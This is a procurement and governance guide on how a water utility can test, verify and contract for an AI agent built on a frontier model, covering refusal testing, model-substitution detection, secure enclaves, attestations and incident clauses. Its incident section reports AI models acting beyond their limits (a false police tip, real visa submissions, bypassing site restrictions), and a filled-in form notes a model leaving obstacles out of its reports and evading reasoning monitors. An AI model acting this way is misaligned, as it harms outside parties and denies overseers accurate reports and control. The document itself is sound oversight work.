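This shows the utility that the evaluator had black-box access, little information and half the time AL1 calls for. The utility itself has even weaker access, because it can test only the product on sale.

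### What to ask for in place of secrets

Some demands are usually unreasonable even from a large customer. For most secrets, though, there is a substitute that answers the buyer's actual question.

| Unreasonable demand | Why a vendor will refuse | Substitute | What the substitute can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards | An assessor who analyses the model on the developer's own servers and can't copy it | Anything the assessor missed |
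| The full system prompt | Competitors could copy it, and attackers could look for loopholes | A list of what the prompt forbids and permits, who can change it, and when it last changed | Whether the wording has loopholes |
| Hazardous test items | They could help an attacker, and a leak would spoil the test | A description of the skills, number and difficulty of the tasks, with sample items from a harmless topic | Whether the real items are as good as the samples |
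| The exact settings of the filters | They would show an attacker what gets through | The share of harmful and harmless requests that the filters blocked in a dated test | How the filters handle new kinds of attack |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access as a substitute for giving an assessor the weights. The assessor can run almost any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

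A harmless sample task should have the same form as the real one. If the developer tests whether Model M can find and exploit a flaw in a company's network, it could show the utility the task of finding a mistake planted in a made-up recipe website. The utility's engineer can then see how many steps a task has, what hints the model gets and how the developer scores it. An assessor who has read the real tasks should confirm in writing that the sample is representative, since a vendor might pick its best one.

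The utility has a stronger claim to see PumpAssist's system prompt than the developer's, because PumpAssist's contains the rules for the utility's own pumps. The water-software company can show it to one engineer under a confidentiality agreement. If the company still refuses, it can give the utility a hash of the prompt, which is a short string of characters computed from a file that changes if even one letter of the file changes. In a later dispute, an assessor can hash the prompt that the company produces to check that it is the same text. The company should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can work out the prompt by hashing guesses.

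### A test the utility can run itself

Suppose the vendor wants to move PumpAssist from version 4.1 of Model M to version 4.2. The utility worries that the new version may agree more often to requests it should refuse, such as silencing a low-chlorine alarm or applying a pump setting without the operator's approval. The utility writes a set of such requests, sends them to both versions and counts the correct refusals. If correct refusals fall from 98% to 94%, the agent wrongly agrees to 6% of the requests instead of 2%, or three times as often.

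The number of prompts depends on how often the utility is willing to be wrong. At 5% significance, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. At 80% power, it accepts a 20% chance of missing a real fall of this size. The standard formula for comparing two proportions then gives the number of prompts for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

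Here p₁ is the old rate of correct refusals and p₂ is the new one. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.98 and 0.94:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 373

Rounding up to 380 prompts per version allows for a few unusable answers. If the rates really are 98% and 94%, the utility should expect about 8 wrong answers from the old version and 23 from the new one. Detecting a smaller fall takes far more prompts, about 1,140 per version for a fall from 98% to 96% and about 3,800 for a fall from 98% to 97%.

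Judging 760 answers at two minutes each takes about 25 hours. The judges shouldn't know which version wrote which answer, and the utility should decide what counts as a correct refusal before anyone reads the answers. It should also send some harmless requests, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would score 100%. If the utility makes 12 separate comparisons over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 46%, so it should repeat the test with fresh prompts before it rejects an upgrade.

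*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) recommends this kind of testing for customers who can't make a developer open its processes to scrutiny. The proposed method starts with automated tools, such as Garak and Promptfoo, that probe the model for general weaknesses. The customer then tests the application in its own setting, with its real rules and types of user, to see which of those weaknesses matter there.

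Pinacho-Davidson rates a dangerous answer as more severe if it appears in ordinary conversation than if someone has to trick the model into giving it. That makes sense in a control room, where a tired operator could trigger the failure by accident. It works less well for catastrophic misuse, because a skilled attacker will be willing to trick the model.

### What the utility's test would miss

The upper bound for clean trials also implies that a 380-prompt test is very likely to miss rare behaviour. A tester who accepts a 5% chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 prompts needs about 30,000 random prompts, according to the formula in Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026). With 380 prompts, the utility has less than a 4% chance of seeing that behaviour.

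A dangerous situation can also be rare in the test but common in use, like the faulty sensor that the simulated shifts never included. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then used by a customer in a snowy region.

Srivastava also proves, under common cryptographic assumptions, that someone could give a model a secret trigger that no feasible amount of outside testing would reveal. This is a worst case, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary model's faults to be so well hidden. But the proof rules out any claim that enough questions will find every fault.

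The utility also cannot usefully test for catastrophic abilities. Testing whether Model M can help someone attack another city's water supply would require hazardous questions, expert judges and a version of the model without safeguards.

### Checking which model is answering

All this evidence concerns particular versions of Model M, and PumpAssist might be running a different one. The developer may have changed the model without notice, or a cloud partner may have substituted a cheaper one.

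The simplest check is the version identifier, a name such as "model-m-4.1" that the service attaches to each answer. The vendor should log it and show it to the utility. The identifier protects well against honest mix-ups, but the provider chooses it, so it doesn't prove which model produced the answer.

Asking a model to identify itself works badly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that models gave at most the name of their family or developer, and correctly answered questions about technical details such as their size less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt could often make a model claim to be another developer's. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of a compressed, cheaper copy, but these did no better than chance.

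Statistical tests can do better, depending on what the tester has access to. If the model is open-weight, the tester can run a copy for comparison. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a copy to calculate how surprising each of 200 answers would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the answers in a similar way, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

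Mei and colleagues tested this method on 26 honest services and wrongly flagged each of them in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, they caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. However, the method had trouble detecting when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it caught this substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. A buyer therefore can't count on it to tell version 4.1 from its immediate predecessor.

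A tester without a copy of a closed model can still monitor it for changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to a service and recorded the probabilities it returned for the next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but their averages are stable enough to reveal a very small amount of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model at a single provider, for more than four months. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks.

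Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. To find them, the researchers send each random prompt three times at the lowest randomness setting and keep the prompts that get different answers. Even a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift the mix of answers when these prompts are sent again later. On most commercial services, finding enough of these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests.

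Such monitoring could catch accidents as well as dishonesty. The same researchers mention faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. But an alarm doesn't identify the cause, which may be something harmless, such as new hardware. Monitoring also can't detect a wrong model that the provider has served since the first day, because nothing changes. The outside evaluator could address this by running these prompts on the release version and giving buyers the results as a baseline.

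The vendor would have to run all of these tests for the utility over its direct connection to Model M, because PumpAssist adds its own prompt and tools to every request. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe.

A hash of the weights can show whether two files are the same model. The developer publishes the hash on the day of the test, and an assessor with access to the servers can later recompute it. This doesn't help the utility directly, because the utility can't see which file produced the answers it receives.

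### Proof from secure hardware

A secure enclave can connect the hash to the answer. It is a sealed environment inside a computer, with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system that uses enclaves for both the test and the later service. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
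2. An enclave starts up with published software and creates a new encryption key. The computer's secure chip hashes the software and signs the hash, together with the new key, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published software. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read them.
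4. The enclave decrypts and hashes both, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The enclave publishes a signed record in a public log. The record ties the hash of the model and the hash of the test to the result.
6. When a customer uses the model later, a new enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops.
7. The customer receives each answer with a signed record that links it to the model and the test result.

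The weights stay hidden from the auditor and the questions from the developer. If PumpAssist worked this way, the utility could check that the model answering its requests was the one that completed 11 of 40 tasks.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9%, partly because of the compression.

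Newer GPUs have their own secure modes, which avoid most of the slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran another 8-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia H100. The secure mode reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one request at a time. Neither experiment involved a frontier model, which needs many GPUs working together. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues described the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limit of the technology.

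The proof also depends on the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but a single broken enclave could then leak the weights. For PumpAssist, the proof would cover only the software inside the enclave, so the vendor could still loosen its own filter or connect a new tool outside it. A signed record also doesn't show that the test was a good one.

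A utility shouldn't make such a proof a condition of purchase in December 2026. It could award a few extra points to a bidder that offers one, and ask every bidder for version identifiers and a promise to report changes.

### How much outside testing is worth

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, and gave the example of testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from the outside, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses have often missed ways around safeguards.

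They also object that an outsider can't test the parts of a system separately, which applies directly to the utility. If PumpAssist refuses a dangerous request, the utility can't tell whether the refusal came from Model M or filter 7. The difference matters only if the vendor loosens the filter. Developers who know what the tests contain can also correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

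An auditor with deeper access can use the model's internal calculations to search for attacks that work, or fine-tune the model to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Documents about how the developer trained and tested the model help the auditor decide where to look.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and carries less risk than deeper access. Its assumption that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice is too generous now that models often recognise tests. But the main point is sound and applies to buyers too. A buyer can use a few hundred prompts to see how PumpAssist handles this utility's alarms, which no system card can show.

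The utility should therefore focus its testing on failures in its own plant, where its engineers know more than the developer does. To assess Model M's dangerous abilities, it has to rely on documents and outsiders with better access. If the only outside evidence comes from a week of black-box questioning, the utility should assume that a determined attacker could get more out of the model than the evaluator did.

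## Contract terms, later checks and false statements

The utility can test some of a vendor's claims but has to trust the vendor on others. Public buyers have relied on vendors' signed statements about cybersecurity and accessibility for years, with mixed results. Their experience is a good guide to what a contract for PumpAssist should contain.

### Four earlier schemes

In March 2024 CISA published a form for companies that sold software to the federal government. The chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, attested that the company built its software in protected environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, recorded where its components came from, and looked for vulnerabilities before release. The company also promised to tell its government customers if any of this stopped being true. If it couldn't attest to a practice,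 it could submit a plan for fixing that.

The form asked about a company's practices rather than their results, so a company could sign it truthfully and still ship a serious flaw. The government doesn't appear to have published how many forms were accurate. In January 2025 President Biden ordered steps towards a programme in which CISA would check a sample of forms against vendors' evidence, but President Trump cancelled that plan in June. In January 2026 OMB dropped the requirement as unproven and burdensome, although the cancelled checks might have supplied some of the missing evidence. Each agency can now decide whether to keep using the form.

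The Pentagon let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit of nine of them found that they weren't meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic, according to Schoemaker's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024). Nine companies are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole industry, but the result led the department to change its policy. It began to grade its confidence in each supplier as low for a self-assessment, medium if officials reviewed the security plan and interviewed the supplier, and high if they inspected the site.

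The Pentagon then proposed CMMC, which would have pushed most suppliers towards the highest grade before they could bid. Suppliers and agencies objected to the bureaucracy and to outside auditors. The revised plan cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It kept audits only for those whose systems would hold sensitive information, where a false statement could do the most damage. Schoemaker cites official estimates that self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for outside assessment and certification. Tillipman explains that the Pentagon now enforces the scheme through a standard contract clause.

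Accessibility reports are much less formal. The vendor fills in a template, stating whether the product supports each requirement fully, partly or not at all. In 2015 the librarian Laura DeLancey compared library database vendors' reports with automated scans of their products and found inaccurate claims. Buyers still ask for the reports, partly because federal purchasing law made them a standard credential. Tillipman adds that vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain a separate federal version. Errors are also fairly easy to find, because anyone with the product can try to use it without a mouse. The utility has no comparable way to check whether Model M can break into a network.

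An outside accountant signs a SOC 2 report, so it doesn't depend on the company's word alone. There seems to be no public study of how often these reports are wrong. SOC 2 reports have lasted because a company can use one report to answer questions from hundreds of customers, and because an accountant who signs carelessly risks losing their licence.

SOC 2 reports have two limits that matter for AI. A company can "carve out" its suppliers, and if the water-software company does this, its report won't cover the developer that runs Model M. After the period covered by a report ends, companies also often send a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The company's managers sign that letter without the accountant's involvement.

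### How an attestation fails

An attestation can fail in at least five ways. A buyer can often spot the signs before asking for any confidential evidence.

| Failure | How it shows | A question that may expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The statement covers a system, version or customer group that differs from the one on the invoice | "Which of these results would change if you tested the product we are buying?" |
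| Boilerplate | The text would fit any product, and every answer is favourable | "What did you test that went worse than you expected?" |
| Outdated version | The test date is earlier than the release date of the version in service | "What has changed since this date?" |
| Signatory without knowledge | The signer can't name the person who ran the test or the record behind the result | "Whom did you ask before you signed, and what did they show you?" |
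| Reseller vouching for the developer | The vendor states facts about training or testing without attaching anything from the developer | "Which sentences here do you know only because the developer told you?" |

A precise score can be worthless if its scope leaves out the system that matters. In September 2025 Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over its cybersecurity statements. The Justice Department alleged that it had given the Pentagon a campus-wide score of 98 out of 110 for a "fictitious" environment that matched none of the systems handling defence information. The settlement did not establish whether the allegation was true. The water-software company could innocently make a similar mistake if it copied the developer's result for the public chatbot into a form about PumpAssist.

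Boilerplate is harder to prove, because a standard sentence may be true. The utility can remove the product's name from the statement and see whether it can still tell what the vendor was selling. It can also ask for the vendor's statement about a different product. If the two match word for word, including the parts on tools and safeguards, probably nobody assessed the products separately.

A chief executive can bind the company but has rarely seen a test log, while the engineer who ran the test may not be authorized to make commitments for it. The software form prioritized authority over first-hand knowledge. The utility can get both by having a vendor officer sign the whole statement and name the employee who confirmed the facts in each section.

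### Terms that answer these failures

The utility's strongest term is to make payment conditional on the attestation. If the form is missing, out of date or lacks important answers, the utility withholds some of the money until the vendor fixes it. A small vendor will object, fairly, that its pay shouldn't depend on paperwork from a developer that rarely responds. The utility could therefore limit the amount withheld to 10% of each invoice, and release it if the vendor shows that it asked the developer in good time and reports the refusal.

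The vendor should renew the statement at least once a year, and sooner if the developer changes the model or the relevant part of its framework. Illinois has a similar rule for a different document. From 2027, large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and renew it every year, when ownership of the model changes, or when the information changes materially. Developers that fail to correct false information in that filing face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

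The contract has to define which changes require the vendor to complete the full form again. Sensible triggers would be a new version number, a looser filter or a new tool. Vendors will object that models change too often to renew the full form each time, but a short update for the other changes would reduce the work. Suppose a full form takes three days and the developer makes 12 changes a year, two of which are new versions. Completing the full form for every change would take 36 days. Completing it only for the two new versions, and spending two hours on a short update for each of the other ten changes, would take about eight and a half days.

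A right to further evidence lets the utility check the statement later, and the utility doesn't have to check every claim. Suppose a form contains 40 factual claims, three of them false. If the utility picks five at random and asks for the records behind them, it has about a 34% chance of picking at least one false claim. With ten, the chance rises to 59%. If the false claims stayed in the form, picking five at random from all 40 at each of three yearly renewals would give a 71% chance. The vendor can't know in advance which claims the utility will pick, so it has a reason to get all of them right.

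Vendors can reasonably object to this right because hundreds of customers might each use it and some of the records contain secrets. The contract can limit the utility to one round of questions a year, plus one after an incident or a material change, and let the vendor give every customer the same answer. It can also list what the utility will accept in place of secret records. The utility may want the right to an audit for the most serious doubts, but only if the contract settles who pays.

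The attestation also has to keep the developer's facts separate from the vendor's. Federal contractors, which must collect attestations from subcontractors under the GSA clause, can be liable if a failure further up the supply chain makes their own certification false, as Tillipman notes. A small water-software company can't force a frontier developer to sign anything, though. If it can't get a signed statement, it should admit this:

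> The developer's system card of 20 September 2026 reports the test results in section 2. We asked the developer on 1 October to confirm them for PumpAssist, and it declined. We have confirmed only that PumpAssist uses Model M 4.1.

This is weaker than the developer's signature but better than a vendor's confident guess. If the contract penalizes every blank field, the vendor will be tempted to guess.

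A cure period is the time a vendor has to fix a breach before the buyer can end the contract. Thirty days is reasonable for correcting a wrong date in an attestation, but far too long for a false statement about a safeguard that is protecting the plant. In that case, the utility should be able to disconnect PumpAssist immediately while the vendor investigates. Vendors worry that a buyer who regrets the deal will use a trivial mistake to get out of it. The utility can address that concern by limiting immediate termination to statements that the vendor knew were false or didn't correct after learning the truth. The parties also need to agree on how service will continue after termination, or the utility may be unable to use its right to terminate.

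### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

If an attestation is renewed only once a year, the utility won't learn from it about incidents that happen between renewals. Several laws and codes set deadlines for developers to report incidents, but the reports mostly go to governments.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
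| Illinois and New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for some other serious harms | The EU's AI Office |

A developer in Illinois has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois General Assembly also requires the state to let the public report these incidents, so the utility could file a report itself if PumpAssist were involved in one.

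However, the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of the weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A utility that wants to know about less serious incidents has to write its own definition.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, is a useful starting point. It sets out voluntary practices for highly capable agents, using the Trump administration's term "super intelligence". It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that didn't become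 an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definition suits a water utility because it covers physical equipment and applies even if no one outside the company is harmed. But it excludes actions that an attacker instructed. If someone hid a command in a maintenance document and PumpAssist followed it and silenced an alarm, NIST, NSA and CISA wouldn't treat this as primarily a control incident. The utility would care just as much about such an incident, so its clause should cover harmful actions whether or not an attacker instructed them.

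### Testing a notice clause on a real case

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. The report describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on paid or protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

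In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, although the site gave none. Anthropic had told the model to generate and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its instructions forbade logins, purchases and personal data, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

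Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They said it took two months to detect and report the tip, and called that delay "unacceptable".

If PumpAssist had run on a Claude model and the utility had wanted notice of cases like this, the deadline for that notice would have depended almost entirely on the wording of the clause.

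| The clause requires notice of | When notice of the Philadelphia tip would be due |
|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents, as Illinois defines them | Almost certainly never |
| Incidents that affect the utility's own service | Never |
| Unauthorised actions on outside systems, within 72 hours of the vendor learning of them | 12 October, if the vendor learned from Anthropic's report |
| The same actions, within 72 hours of the developer learning of them | 3 October at the latest |
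| The same actions, with a check of test logs every 14 days that catches them | 4 August at the latest |

The fourth row uses a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). If those incidents include the tip, at least nine of the nearly 12 weeks passed before the company knew. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the last week or two. The utility should therefore ask how often the developer checks its agents' logs, as well as how fast it reports what it finds.

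The case also shows why the clause should mention implicit limits. A vendor could argue that Haiku 4.5 was following its instructions because nobody had told it not to submit forms, but few people would accept that as permission to lie to the police. The clause should also apply whether or not harm results, since it was only by luck that a spam filter made this case harmless.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case closer to the utility's situation. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. An agent practicing on a simulated pump station could similarly operate the real controls if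 the simulation crashed and it could reach them.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this. The precaution is sensible, but it changes the evidence behind later attestations. A vendor that had promised to test on the live web could no longer truthfully say that it was doing so, and a model might more easily recognise an imitation of the web. A notice clause should therefore cover major changes in how the developer tests, even those that make testing safer.

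A first notice may also be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and in it a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious. An officer who signed "three incidents" on 31 July would have been sincere and wrong, so the clause needs a duty to correct earlier statements:

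> The vendor will notify the utility within 72 hours of learning that Model M, or a closely related model, took or nearly took a significant action on a real system outside the limits its operator set or clearly intended. This applies whether or not an attacker caused the action. The vendor will require the same notice from the developer if it can. The vendor will correct any earlier notice or attestation within 72 hours of learning that it was wrong.

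Vendors object to a clause like this because early facts are often mistaken, and details of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations partly for that reason and partly at their request. Customers may also start to ignore notices if they receive one for every shortened link. The first notice can therefore be brief and omit names, and a monthly list can cover minor cases. But the utility can't rely on detecting an incident itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in the three break-ins from July, none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

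The White House has called for faster disclosure than a 72-hour rule would require. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that it didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose. The task force later put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. Until that process exists and reaches private buyers, the utility still needs its own clause.

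### Who can punish a false statement

The Illinois ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers what large developers say about following their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt only if it was also reasonable.

Suppose a developer claims that Model M completed 11 of 40 intrusion tasks. If the testers followed a careful procedure but a hidden software fault made them miss three successes, the exception would probably protect the developer. If the developer believed the figure but nobody had opened the logs, it acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. If it knew that the model had completed 21 tasks in another valid run, the statement could be misleading even though the figure of 11 was true.

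California's law, in force since January 2026, contains much the same ban and exception. These bans look fairly secure for now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three serious federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Cases may be most likely to come from employees, since outsiders rarely see the records. Illinois legislation protects safety staff who report a violation and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

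Under the False Claims Act, a company that bills the federal government is liable if it knowingly makes a false claim for payment or a false statement material to one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so an executive can't escape liability by choosing not to read the test log. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that labeling a requirement a "condition of payment" in a contract helps to show that a false statement about it was material but doesn't settle the question.

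In March 2025 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, settled allegations about its cybersecurity score, among others, for $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 on the Pentagon's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that its score was actually −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The original score might have been an honest mistake, but the 11-month delay in correcting it was much harder to excuse.

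The utility isn't a federal agency, so the act wouldn't normally cover its purchase. It might apply if the utility paid for PumpAssist with a federal grant, and many states have similar laws for state money. Otherwise the utility would have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. With that cap, if PumpAssist costs $200,000 a year, the utility could recover no more than $200,000 for an attack that cost it $5 million. A vendor can reasonably refuse unlimited liability for honest errors, since its insurer may not cover them, but it has a weaker case for capping liability for statements it knew were false.

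The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business claims, including those by vendors that only resell access to a model, without proving that the company meant to deceive. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection probe that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. It has not announced a finding against either company, so a buyer shouldn't treat the probe as evidence that their statements were false. The buyer can ask whether a vendor has had to correct any public safety claim as a result of the probe.

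### More accurate, or only vaguer?

A lawyer reviewing an attestation will often want to remove specific claims, such as "Model M completed 11 of 40 tasks", because they are much easier to prove false than vague ones, such as "we take cyber risk seriously". The FTC's record partly supports this caution. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, and cited independent tests that put the accuracy at 53% on general text. The FTC would have had a harder case if Workado had called its detector "highly accurate".

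The Illinois act leaves plenty of room for this kind of caution, because it penalizes misleading statements but requires only "summaries" of test results. The Pentagon's scheme left less room because MORSECORP had to give a number on a fixed scale, which the consultant could show was wrong. Liability therefore seems more likely to improve accuracy when the buyer chooses the questions and requires specific answers, and it probably makes statements vaguer when the vendor chooses what to say. No study seems to have compared the two for AI, so this conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives and a few cases.

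Liability may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the task force that tells AI companies to disclose every incident, so a company might reasonably fear that its disclosure will be used in an FTC case. The White House seems to have recognised the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

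The threat of liability hasn't stopped leading AI companies from disclosing problems so far. In October, months after the FTC began its probe, Curi and colleagues noted that these companies were publishing more accounts of their models' misbehaviour. But the White House was also pressing them hard to disclose, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a small vendor would do.

The utility can reduce this fear by writing a contract that treats a reported error more leniently than a concealed one. If the vendor discovers that Model M actually completed 14 tasks and reports this within 72 hours, it would owe nothing for the mistake, although the utility could still reconsider how it uses PumpAssist. If the vendor hid the error for a month, it would lose the 10% the utility had held back, and the utility could end the contract.

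## A filled-in attestation for one released model

Model M is invented, so its developer could answer every question, but a form about a real model has gaps. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday work. A buyer can fill in much of a one-page form about Astra from public documents.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main findings and comments on them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the products that contain the models, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards. The rules come from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The outside evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a 1 December report by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing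 body.

In the form, "not public" means that no public answer was found. OpenAI may have published one, so the buyer should treat such an entry as a question to ask, not as a refusal to answer.

| Field | Entry in early December 2026 | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and product | GPT-6.2 Astra, in ChatGPT Work, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers | Stated by the developer | OpenAI, launch page |
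| Cyber finding | Meets the "Critical" threshold | Supported by an outside body | Mowshowitz, quoting the card; AI Security Institute |
| Biological and chemical finding | Meets the "High" threshold | Stated by the developer | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
| AI self-improvement finding | Meets "High", the first model OpenAI has released at that level | Stated by the developer | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
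| Who accepted the remaining risk | No name or job title | Not public | None found |
| Internal use | OpenAI uses the model itself, with controls similar to those for customers | Stated by the developer | Mowshowitz, summarising the card |
| Capability test, cyber | Broke into a hardened simulated network in 12 of 12 runs, safeguards off | Supported by an outside body | AI Security Institute |
| Safeguard tests | Resistance to jailbreaks got worse, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses | Stated by the developer | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
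| Behaviour tests | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work | Stated by the developer | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
| Test recognition and monitoring | More signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests | Stated by the developer | Mowshowitz, quoting the card |
| Condition for withholding | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless extra safeguards reduce it enough | Stated by the developer | OpenAI, framework |
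| Limits in service | Safeguards that block requests, and monitoring | Stated by the developer | OpenAI, safeguards page |
| Rollback: who orders it, to which version, how fast | No answer | Not public | None found |
| Notice to customers of an urgent rollback or restriction | No answer | Not public | None found |
| Last drill and its result | No answer | Not public | None found |

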